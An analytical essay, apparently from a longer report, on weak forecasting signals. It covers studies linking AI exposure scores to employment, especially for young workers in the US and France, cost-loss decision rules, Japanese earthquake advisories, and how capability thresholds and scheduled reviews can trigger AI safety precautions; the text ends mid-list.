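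*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared two kinds of occupational score with changes in American employment from 2019 to 2024. The older score, Frey and Osborne's probability of computerization, was published in 2017, before the outcomes, so the comparison tested a forecast. The newer score rates how widely and successfully people used Microsoft's Copilot for an occupation's activities during 2024, the last year of the period, so that comparison can show only a link in hindsight.

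The paper covers 70 occupations, which it groups by the older score:

| Probability of computerization | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 36 | −3% | 21 (58%) | +26% |
| 30% to 70% | 18 | −6% | 11 (61%) | +21% |
| Under 30% | 16 | +8% | 8 (50%) | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did best on average, as the score predicts, but the score was a poor guide to which occupations would shrink. Of the 40 occupations that shrank, 21 had a high-risk rating, as did 15 of the 30 that didn't shrink. The likelihood ratio of a high-risk rating is 0.525/0.5, or 1.05, so the rating should hardly change a forecast of whether an occupation will shrink.

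Broady and colleagues don't report explained variance, but it can be calculated from their tables, which list every occupation. When each occupation counts equally, the older score explains about 2% of the variance in employment growth, and the correlation of −0.15 is not statistically significant. This result depends heavily on one of the seventy occupations, fashion models, whose employment rose 131% despite a 98% probability of computerization. Without them, the score explains 8% of the variance and the correlation of −0.29 is significant.

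The Copilot score explains less than 0.5% of the variation with or without the models. This is a poor result, because the 70 occupations come from lists of the 40 highest and 40 lowest scores, and comparing extremes usually makes a correlation look stronger than it is.

Total employment rose by 4% in the occupations that use AI most and fell by 1% in those that use it least. But the low-use group consists largely of manual jobs, and it lost 9.5% of its employment in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Between 2023 and 2024, employment fell by about 0.5% in the high-use group and rose by 2.4% in the low-use group. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, and Broady and colleagues call their results descriptive.

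The test also lacks a reference forecast to compare the scores against. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51% and switchboard operator jobs by 47%, and both occupations had very high risk scores. If these occupations were already shrinking quickly before 2019, a forecaster could have predicted the losses without any score.

### Observed exposure and official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory tried to improve on theoretical ratings by adding data on what people do with AI. They call their measure observed exposure and build it in four steps:

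1. List each occupation's tasks, using a government database that covers about 800 occupations.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast.
3. Count a task as covered if Claude's records show enough work-related use. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half.
4. Average the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

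If workers spend 40% of their time on a task that Claude fully automates, 20% on one where it assists them and the rest on tasks it doesn't cover, their occupation's exposure is 0.4 + 0.2/2, or 50%. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with zero exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared these scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, programmers' projected growth over the decade would be about 4.5 points below that of an occupation with no exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight, and they don't report in the main text how much of the variation in projected growth it explains. They found no such relationship for the theoretical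 ratings alone.

They say the result provides some validation, but it is a link between two predictions made at about the same time. Nobody yet knows what employment will be in 2034. Suppose the projections have a correlation of a with actual growth, and the score has a correlation of b with the projections. The score's correlation with actual growth can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

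If a is 0.5 and b is −0.2, the correlation between the score and employment growth could be anywhere from −0.95 to 0.75. The score's agreement with a fairly good projection would therefore not show even whether a higher score goes with faster or slower growth. If the score is related to growth only through what the projection already captures, the correlation is −0.1. The score then explains 1% of the variance in growth by itself and adds nothing for a forecaster who has the projection.

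The official projections may not be a good standard either. Massenkoff and McCrory, citing an earlier working paper by Massenkoff, write that the projections have been right about direction but have added little beyond a straight-line continuation of past trends. A score that agrees with the projections may therefore just identify occupations that were already growing slowly. Massenkoff and McCrory also describe a well-known attempt to identify jobs that employers could move abroad. That study rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them had kept growing at a healthy rate.

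Forecasters will be able to test observed exposure properly within a few years, because Anthropic has published the scores. They can predict each occupation's growth after 2025 from its earlier growth, then check whether adding observed exposure makes the predictions more accurate.

### Scores that change with their source

Two reasonable ways of measuring exposure to AI can lead to opposite conclusions about employment. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), the economist Michelle Yin describes a study in which four language models rated exposure from the same task descriptions. The share of occupations rated as having high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When the researchers linked the ratings to local employment data, higher exposure predicted job losses with one model's ratings and job gains with another's.

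The formula above shows how this reversal can happen. Two scores can correlate with each other at 0.99 while one has a correlation of 0.05 with employment and the other −0.05. When the true link is this weak, small differences in measurement can determine the sign of the measured correlation. The reversal doesn't show that exposure has no effect.

Records of actual use have a different problem, because the people who use an AI product are not typical workers. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but generate 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and generate 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much this matters by rebuilding observed exposure ten times with usage data from different products and dates. They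 kept everything else the same, including the theoretical ratings and the 13.1 million employment observations from 2015 to 2024.

The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points in the latest. Even the larger fall is tiny, since if 95% of the people in the data had jobs, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.01 and explain 0.01% of the variance. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

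Yin and Ogut then reweighted the usage data to match each occupation's share of employment. This reduced the estimate based on Claude by 93%, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce, fell by 42% and remained significant. Reweighting also weakened the link between exposure and officially projected growth, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. The Claude and Copilot estimates compare employment before and after 2022, but interpreting them causally would require a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on which product supplied the data.

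Theoretical ratings may also measure something broader than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, examined 773 occupations and found that two of the most-cited scores correlated at 0.85 and 0.70 with an index of the cognitive ability a job requires. Both scores were associated with higher wages, but with lower wages after adjusting for cognitive content. A third score, based on the text of patents, was almost unrelated to the other two, and its association with wages did not reverse. A forecaster who uses either of the first two is largely comparing office work with manual work, so anything else that affects office workers can look like an effect of AI. This is a serious problem for studies of young workers, most of which rely on such ratings.

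### Employment of young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms present in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the growth of the less exposed jobs, the shortfall is

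1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young people also left those jobs at a lower rate. Total employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as contemporaneous patterns and caution against treating them as causal estimates. They do not report how much of the variation between occupations exposure explains. They do show how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes after adjusting for other differences, here using firms observed since 2018:

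| Adjustment | Gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to 3 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them barely changes the result. The adjustment uses a measure of sensitivity to interest rates based on earlier rate changes that mostly affected goods industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office work.

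Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, but the reason is unclear. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make education a rival explanation to AI. Or AI may be best at replacing the knowledge people acquire in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But even among occupations that employ few graduates, the exposed ones did worse, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

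Employment trends before ChatGPT further complicate the evidence. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, rising about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level. If it had only been returning to normal, the decline would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back to its old level.

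The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed (95% interval −5.5 to 1.1), compared with 13.2 points less in ADP's payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and young people may have moved to smaller firms outside its sample.

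Other details fit an AI explanation better than its rivals. The losses were greatest where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower growth in employment among young workers, and the effect shrank steadily with age. The fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was also largest in the states that use Claude most. But Yin and Ogut's findings about who uses Claude apply here too. Lambert and Schindler also found that controlling for remote work substantially weakens the link between exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data and suspect that differences between the data sets explain why.

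The pattern has held in one small test on new data. The first version of the study used figures up to July 2025, when the gap was 15%. Extending the gap's average growth since November 2022 would have predicted about 20% for June 2026, and assuming no change would have predicted 15%. The actual gap was 19%. This single case is evidence that the trend persisted, but it doesn't show what caused it.

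Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same pattern in the monthly government survey of households. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, although their method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. The two results are compatible because young people who fail to find a first job often don't count as unemployed in an exposed occupation. Both comparisons are contemporaneous, and the exposure scores use data from late 2025, after most of the outcomes.

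### Hiring of young workers in France

A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris examined hiring instead of employment. It combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. The researchers used a language model to rate how exposed more than 1,500 occupations were to AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* adds that this difference of 20.8 points was only 3.8 points among people over 50. Hires of young people on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed, so firms did not simply switch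 to temporary contracts.

A 28% fall in hiring is a much smaller loss than a 28% fall in jobs. The number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. If there had been 100 hires and 100 endings a year at the start, there would now be about 72 hires and 77 endings, a net loss of five jobs a year.

In the firm survey, nearly 600 of about 6,000 firms reported using AI intensively in early 2026, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since late 2022, hiring of young people had followed a weaker trend at these firms than at others, but their total employment had not fallen significantly relative to other firms. The survey measured AI use only in 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so it can't establish which came first. The researchers make no causal claim, and they mention higher interest rates,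 remote work and the technology industry's contraction after the pandemic as other possible causes. Permanent hiring of young people also fell in the occupations least exposed to AI, which suggests a general slump that AI may have made worse in the exposed ones.

The United States and France both had a pandemic, a rise in interest rates and a shift to remote work, and all three could have affected young office workers in the same way. Results from both countries therefore provide little more evidence about the cause than results from one would, but they are better evidence that the pattern is real, because the data, exposure ratings and labor laws differ.

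A Brookings review calls current findings weak signals about the future and says it is premature to claim that particular groups have been harmed. It cites one study in which unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI, and another in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It also warns against relying on companies' own explanations, because an executive would rather blame layoffs on AI than admit to hiring too many people. These are good reasons to doubt estimates of AI's effect, but weaker reasons to doubt that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have worsened, since the payroll and hiring records measure that directly.

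### One occupation and a whole group

In the American payroll data, employment of young workers rose in about 60% of occupations in the fifth least exposed to AI and about 30% in the fifth most exposed. If the two groups contain equal numbers of occupations, learning that an occupation is in the most exposed group lowers the probability of growth from the base rate of 45% to 30%. Across these two groups, exposure explains 9% of the variance in whether employment rose. If the shares for the three middle fifths are evenly spaced between 60% and 30%, exposure explains about 4.5% across all occupations.

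These figures were also calculated after the growth had occurred. Someone forecasting a single occupation should make a smaller adjustment and give more weight to that occupation's own recent trend. In Broady and colleagues' data, personal financial advisors and market research analysts were among the heaviest users of AI, and their employment grew by 29% and 27%, respectively.

The same gap is much more informative about a large group. Suppose outcomes for individual occupations have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, close to the 26 points in Broady and colleagues' tables. The chance that a randomly chosen exposed occupation does worse than a randomly chosen unexposed one is then

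Φ(gap / (25 × √2)).

For averages over 100 independent occupations in each group, the standard deviation of the difference is only 25 × √(2/100), or 3.5 points:

| Average gap | Chance that one exposed occupation does worse | Chance that the average of 100 does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points (no adjustment) | 69% | over 99% |
| 9 points (adjusted for education) | 60% | over 99% |
| 2.2 points (national survey, 2022–24) | 52% | 73% |

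The last column implies too much confidence, because a recession in office work or a change in interest rates would affect many of the 100 at once.

For young workers in exposed occupations as a group, a forecaster can reasonably expect hiring to stay weak for some months. If the 19% gap kept growing at its average pace since November 2022, it would reach about 24% by June 2027. A forecaster can project that growth or assume no change without deciding how much of the gap AI caused. The cause matters more over longer periods, because a gap due to interest rates or pandemic schooling should eventually close, while one due to AI could keep growing as the systems improve. The youth figures are also little help in forecasting total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was still growing when all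 ages were counted.

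## When to act on a weak signal

A weak signal is worth acting on if it changes which choice is best. Whether it does depends on how burdensome a precaution would be and what it would prevent, so two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably respond differently.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used a simple model of this decision since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes someone who can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or pay nothing and suffer a loss L if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or

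p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. One study that Richardson cites found a ratio of 12.5% for gritting roads. A council with that ratio should send out its trucks whenever the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, even though no ice will form on most nights near that threshold.

The rule also shows who can use the warning sign for fast-growing research topics. A topic's chance of tripling was 13.5% overall, 26.8% if it was flagged and 7.2% if it wasn't. Suppose a research funder loses $100,000 in delays whenever a topic triples before the funder has recruited specialist reviewers. The funder should recruit early for every topic if this costs less than $7,200 per topic, and for none if it costs more than $26,800. The flag affects the decision only between those costs, where the cost-loss ratio is between 7.2% and 26.8% and the funder should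 recruit just for flagged topics.

Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

value = (cost without the forecast − cost with it) / (cost without the forecast − cost with perfect foresight).

For the 223 topics in the test, 30 of which tripled, the funder's total costs in thousands of dollars would have been:

| Cost-loss ratio | Best single policy without the flag | Following the flag | Perfect foresight | Value of following the flag |
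|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,115 (recruit for all) | 1,455 | 150 | −35% |
| 10% | 2,230 (recruit for all) | 1,810 | 300 | 22% |
| 13.5% | 3,000 (recruit for none) | 2,059 | 405 | 36% |
| 20% | 3,000 (recruit for none) | 2,520 | 600 | 20% |
| 25% | 3,000 (recruit for none) | 2,875 | 750 | 6% |
| 40% | 3,000 (recruit for none) | 3,940 | 1,200 | −52% |

At cost-loss ratios of 5% and 40%, following the flag would waste money, but the funder can ignore it, so its value is zero. The flag is most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because without it the funder would have no reason to prefer always acting or never acting. Its value is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, 63.3% − 26.9%, or about 36%.

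The same flag explains only 7% of the variance. The two figures are compatible because, as Murphy showed in 1966, the Brier skill score measures a forecast's overall value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Four-fifths of these users would gain nothing from this flag, which lowers the overall figure to 7%.

Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly. Richardson lists ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards and 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft. Forecasts of rare events suit users with low ratios. In one of his examples, heavy rain fell on about 2% of occasions. Forecasts of it five days ahead had a skill score of only 6%, but they delivered up to about 60% of the possible saving to the users they suited best. The topic flag is less useful to people with low ratios, because the 13.5% base rate already justifies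 most cheap preparations without it.

Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers choosing a direction to select topics that meet criteria much like those of the flag. In a cost-loss calculation, where C is the cost of switching and L is the benefit of entering a topic before it triples, the right choice depends on the researcher's ratio of C to L. A doctoral student who has not yet chosen a subject may have a ratio of 10% and should follow the flag, while a professor with a laboratory full of specialized equipment may have a ratio of 50% and should not.

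These values are the most a user could have gained, because they come from the same outcomes as the probabilities. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, warns that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if the sample used to choose the threshold was too small. Both warnings apply to the topic flag. If the base rate were 5%, a flagged topic would have an 11% chance of tripling, and a funder with a ratio of 13.5% should no longer recruit for any topic. A cautious funder who moves only half as far from the base rate would use probabilities of 20% for flagged topics and 10% for unflagged ones, which halves the range of ratios for which the flag changes the decision.

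### Partial protection, irreversible harm, waiting and trust

Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If a precaution prevents a share e of it, the threshold becomes

p > C/(eL).

If recruiting reviewers costs 10% of the potential loss, it is worthwhile for flagged topics only if it prevents at least 37% of that loss. At 37%, the break-even probability is 10%/0.37, or about 27%, which is the probability for a flagged topic. Some precautions are useful even if the outcome never occurs. If the reviewers are worth $4,000 to the funder whatever happens, the net cost falls from $10,000 to $6,000 per topic, and the funder should recruit for all topics, whether or not they are flagged.

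The basic model treats a loss of $9 million as exactly nine times as bad as a loss of $1 million. Richardson notes this limitation and replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each result is for the person deciding. Suppose a firm worth $10 million faces a 5% chance of losing $9 million, and insurance costs $600,000. The cost-loss ratio is 6.7%, so the simple rule is against buying it. But if equal proportional losses matter equally to the firm, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and the threshold falls to

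(ln 10 − ln 9.4) / (ln 10 − ln 1) = 2.7%.

A firm should insure against a loss it could not recover from, even if that loss is unlikely. Irreversible harm justifies acting at lower probabilities for the same reason. Precautions can be irreversible too, and then it may be better to wait.

Waiting is worthwhile if useful information will arrive soon. A funder with a ratio of 10% who recruits for every topic immediately spends $10,000 per topic. One who waits for the flag and recruits only for flagged topics spends an average of $8,100 per topic, including losses on missed explosions. Waiting stops being the better choice if it raises the cost of recruiting by more than 59%, or if more than about 22% of the explosions that the flag identifies happen before the new reviewers can start.

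The last omission is the cost of false alarms to later warnings. The topic flag produced 52 false alarms and 19 hits, or 2.7 false alarms per hit. Someone who acts on a probability of p should expect (1 − p)/p false alarms per hit, which is 4 at a probability of 20% and 99 at 1%. These false alarms are not mistakes if the precaution is cheap enough, but people may still stop listening. If each false alarm costs an extra amount T in lost trust, the threshold rises to

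p > (C + T)/(L + T).

If C is $10,000 and L is $100,000, the funder should stop acting on the flag once T exceeds about $23,000. T is difficult to estimate. An organization can keep T low by publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance, so that people don't mistake a normal number of them for failure.

### Earthquake advisories

Earthquake forecasting deals with large relative increases in very small probabilities. Nobody can predict the time, place and size of an earthquake precisely enough to plan an evacuation, but earthquakes cluster, so one makes others more likely for a while. According to *A decision-making approach for operational earthquake forecasting*, the daily probability of a severe earthquake is often below 1% even when the hazard is elevated, and researchers have not yet agreed on a comprehensive framework for making decisions with such low probabilities.

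Since December 2022, Japan's policy has been to issue an advisory for its northern Pacific coast after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in or near the zones where it expects the largest ones. A Cabinet Office leaflet, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報とは*, puts the chance of a huge earthquake at about 0.1% in an ordinary week and about 1% in the week after such a shock. The higher figure comes from 1,529 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2021. In 19 cases (1.2%), another earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more followed within 500 kilometers and seven days.

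The tenfold increase is a rough estimate. If the cases were independent, 19 events would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.7% and 1.9%. The 0.1% comes from an official estimate that one stretch of coast has about a 90% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years. For magnitude 9 earthquakes along the Kuril trench, the official estimate is 7% to 40% in 30 years, or 0.005% to 0.03% a week. The increase therefore compares a worldwide average with the most active local section, and nobody has measured it directly for this coast.

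If the advisory is in force one week in a hundred and the official probabilities are right, it explains about 0.07% of the variance in whether a huge earthquake happens in a given week. Only about 9% of huge earthquakes would happen during an advisory. The advisory can still be useful, because precautions that cost between 0.1% and 1% of the damage they would prevent are worth taking only while it is in force. A precaution that would prevent $50,000 of damage in a huge earthquake is worth up to $50 in an ordinary week and $500 in an advisory week.

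The official instructions fit this calculation. *Nippon.com*'s *Earthquake Advisory* (2025) describes the first advisory, which covered 182 municipalities in December 2025. Officials asked residents to be ready to leave at any hour, carry essentials, and check their furniture and emergency supplies. They did not ask people to evacuate in advance or close schools and railways. The government issued a second advisory in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan issues advisory for risk of mega-quake after 7.5-magnitude earthquake* (2026) notes that no huge earthquake had followed the first.

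Neither advisory was a failed forecast. If the probability is 1%, there is a 98% chance that the event won't follow either of two advisories, and it would take 69 advisories to have an even chance of it following at least one. The record so far is therefore too short to show whether the 1% is accurate.

A survey in Rikuzentakata, a city on the affected coast, gives a little evidence about how residents responded. Officials surveyed 1,000 adults after the second advisory, and 47% replied. According to the local newspaper report *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026), 90% thought the advisories were still necessary, and 58% had known about them beforehand, up from 39% in the previous survey. But 31% had done nothing in response. The city's disaster chief expected people to get used to the advisories and was watching whether they would make a habit of checking their supplies or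 of ignoring the warning. The report doesn't give a matching figure for inaction after the first advisory, so it is too early to tell which habit is forming.

Warnings can also falsely reassure people. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, describes the aftershock forecasts that Japan published after 15 earthquakes between 1998 and 2016. The forecasting method ignored the possibility of a stronger shock. In 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later. Japan's weather agency then stopped publishing such forecasts during the first week after a large earthquake. Worldwide since 1980, more than 10% of first shocks of magnitude 6 or more have been followed by a larger earthquake within 60 days and 100 kilometers. This is far higher than the 1% in the advisory because it counts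 any larger earthquake, not only those above magnitude 7.8, so a probability is hard to use without the exact definition of the outcome.

### Automatic triggers, scheduled reviews and graded responses

Organizations that track an indicator can act automatically when it crosses a threshold, review it on fixed dates, or increase their response in steps as the predicted outcome becomes more likely.

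Automatic action makes sense when delay would do great harm and the action is easy to undo. Japan's earthquake early-warning system, which is separate from the advisories, detects the first faint tremors and alerts people before the strong shaking arrives, too quickly for anyone to deliberate first. On 16 October 2026 it estimated a magnitude of 9.9 for an earthquake that was 6.9 and much farther away, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The system warned a large part of the country to expect shaking of up to 7, the top of the Japanese scale, but the strongest recorded was 1. The agency canceled the warning after eight minutes, and the error temporarily disrupted some trains. Such an error is tolerable if it is rare and the system saves lives when strong shaking does occur, but it would be much less tolerable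 if the automatic response were to evacuate a city.

The week-long advisories have preset criteria too, but officials check the data before issuing one. In April 2026, they examined the location and size of the earthquake and published the advisory about two and a half hours later (Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について*, 2026). The criteria prevent a long argument over whether to warn the public, and the check catches measurement errors. Most indicators of AI progress change over weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time for such a check.

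The advisory also has an expiry date. Of the 27 huge earthquakes that followed within 30 days in the worldwide data, 19 came in the first week, 16 of them in the first three days. The other eight came in the remaining 23 days, a rate of 0.16% a week, close to the ordinary 0.1%. Keeping the advisory for a month would have caused a lot of inconvenience for little extra warning. Anyone who publishes an indicator can do the same calculation to decide how long a signal should count.

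An organization can grade its response by applying the cost-loss rule to each precaution separately. At a probability of 10%, it takes every precaution with a cost-loss ratio below 10%, and adds those with higher ratios only if the probability rises. A leaflet from Ishinomaki City contrasts two Japanese systems. Advisories for the northern coast always carry the same instructions, while those for the Nankai Trough, farther south, vary with the situation. Fixed instructions are easier to remember, but varying them suits a signal that comes in different strengths. With either system, an organization should avoid starting and stopping an expensive program each time the probability crosses a threshold. It can do this by setting the threshold for stopping somewhat below the one for starting.

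In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks designed to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

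The same report recommends explicit triggers for reassessment. For example, Sarma and colleagues would revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are consistent because such a trigger commits an organization only to reconsidering its plans.

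However, a trigger that only prompts reassessment can be too weak. Policy may not have changed after earlier milestones because trip wires don't work, or equally because nobody had agreed beforehand what the milestones would mean. If the second explanation is right, a commitment to hold another discussion may not help much. A reasonable compromise is to prepare a default response that officials can override only if they publish their reasons. This leaves room for judgment but makes an inconvenient result harder to ignore.

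The triggers also need to include a required success rate. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach two working weeks (80 hours) around May 2027. An organization that required 80% success would wait longer.

Sarma and colleagues match the trigger to the decision. They would base security measures on demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. They would base help for displaced workers on observed changes in employment, but they want governments to set up retraining and benefit systems beforehand, because that takes years. They also recognize that governments can prepare too much. Almost any spending looks justified when compared only with a catastrophe, and badly designed rules can hinder useful research.

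AI developers' safety frameworks follow the first of these principles. According to Sarma and colleagues, these frameworks require stronger protections when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, even if it is not yet widely used. OpenAI reached such thresholds in 2025, when it raised three of its own risk ratings.

An alert has to come early enough for the protections to be ready. If a capability grows exponentially, the highest safe level for the alert is

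alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−(time between tests + time to respond)/doubling time).

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs four months to strengthen its security. If the relevant capability doubles every seven months, the developer can set its alert at half the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every 3.6 months, the developer must set the alert at 26% of that level. For a danger that begins with tasks of 160 hours, the alert would be at about 42 hours instead of 80. A developer that kept the old alert after progress sped up would have only 3.6 months for seven months of testing and preparation. The calculation leaves out measurement error, which is large for long tasks and would justify an even lower alert.

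Scheduled reviews make people consider whether an expected event has failed to occur, which is also evidence but wouldn't set off a trigger. The interval between reviews has to match the pace of change. At the current doubling time, METR's measure grows about tenfold between annual reviews and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Quarterly reviews, with a trigger for large surprises in between, would suit most organizations that follow AI.

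### A log of three signals

Suppose a training agency wants to know whether call-center employment in its region will be at least 10% lower this December than last December. A drop that large has happened in 20% of comparable regions and years. The agency can buy retraining places for $300,000, which would prevent $1 million in losses if employment drops that much, so the cost-loss ratio is 30%. It can also compile a list of training providers, which has a cost-loss ratio of 10%. It does this immediately because the 20% base rate is above that ratio.

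The agency follows three yes-or-no signals and writes down their likelihood ratios in advance, using hit rates and false-alarm rates from past cases:

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest employers freeze hiring by January | 45% | 25% | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Job advertisements fall by a quarter by March | 48% | 30% | 1.60 | 0.74 |
| Half of employers plan to automate calls, in a June survey | 60% | 35% | 1.71 | 0.62 |

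The employers freeze hiring, advertisements fall, and the survey finds fewer automation plans than the signal requires:

| Date | Result | Ratio used | Odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.250 | 20% | Compile list of providers |
| January | Yes | 1.80 | 0.450 | 31% | Wait for the March figures |
| March | Yes | 1.25 | 0.564 | 36% | Pay a deposit on the places |
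| June | No | 0.62 | 0.347 | 26% | Cancel the places |

In January the probability is just above the threshold. Buying the places then would save an expected $10,000, which is too little to justify committing if they will still be available in March.

In March the agency reduces the second likelihood ratio from 1.60 to 1.25, because a hiring freeze and a fall in advertisements partly measure the same thing. It assumes that the two signals have a correlation of 0.3 among regions with the same outcome, so it divides the sum of their log likelihood ratios by 1.3. A provider offers to hold the places until June for a nonrefundable deposit of $30,000, and the agency would owe the other $270,000 only if it went ahead. Buying the places outright would now save an expected $61,000. Paying the deposit and deciding after the survey would save an expected $68,000, so the agency pays the deposit.

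By June the agency can't recover the deposit, so it should buy the places only if the probability exceeds the remaining cost divided by the loss, which is 27%. The probability is 26%, so the agency cancels. If it had used the full ratio of 1.60 in March, without correcting for overlap, the June probability would have been 31% and it would have bought the places. The decision depends on the size of that correction, which the agency only assumed, so it should record the assumption next to the result.

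In December the agency scores every entry. If employment hasn't fallen by 10%, the June forecast has a squared error of 0.066, worse than the base rate's 0.040. One case can't show that the signals were useless. To find out, the agency would need to keep such logs for many regions, including those where it took no action.

### What a published indicator should report

Mizrahi and colleagues asked 20 earthquake forecasting experts how to develop, test and communicate forecasts. The experts encouraged forecasters to compare their forecasts with a benchmark, test them on future events, use reproducible methods, be transparent, and design their publications with the people who use them. They did not agree on strict requirements for models.

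The topic flag meets several of these standards. Khanbayov and Kurban published their code, all four counts from their test, and a list of candidate topics that anyone can check against future proceedings. They did not report a margin of error. A user of any indicator needs to know:

- the exact outcome and the period in which it must occur, with a rule for doubtful cases;
- the base rate, and how well a simple forecast such as a continued trend does without the indicator;
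- the number of cases with and without the signal, and how many of each had the outcome (for a continuous indicator, the correlation and a plot of the cases);
- the improvement in forecasts on new data, with an interval that allows for related cases;
- how many other indicators, thresholds and horizons the researchers tried, and when they fixed the final choice;
- the lead time after publication delays, and how long a signal should count before it expires;
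- the correlation with indicators that forecasters already use;
- dated copies of the data as first published, including any later changes to the method;
- the range of cost-loss ratios for which the indicator would change a decision, and the number of false alarms to expect per hit;
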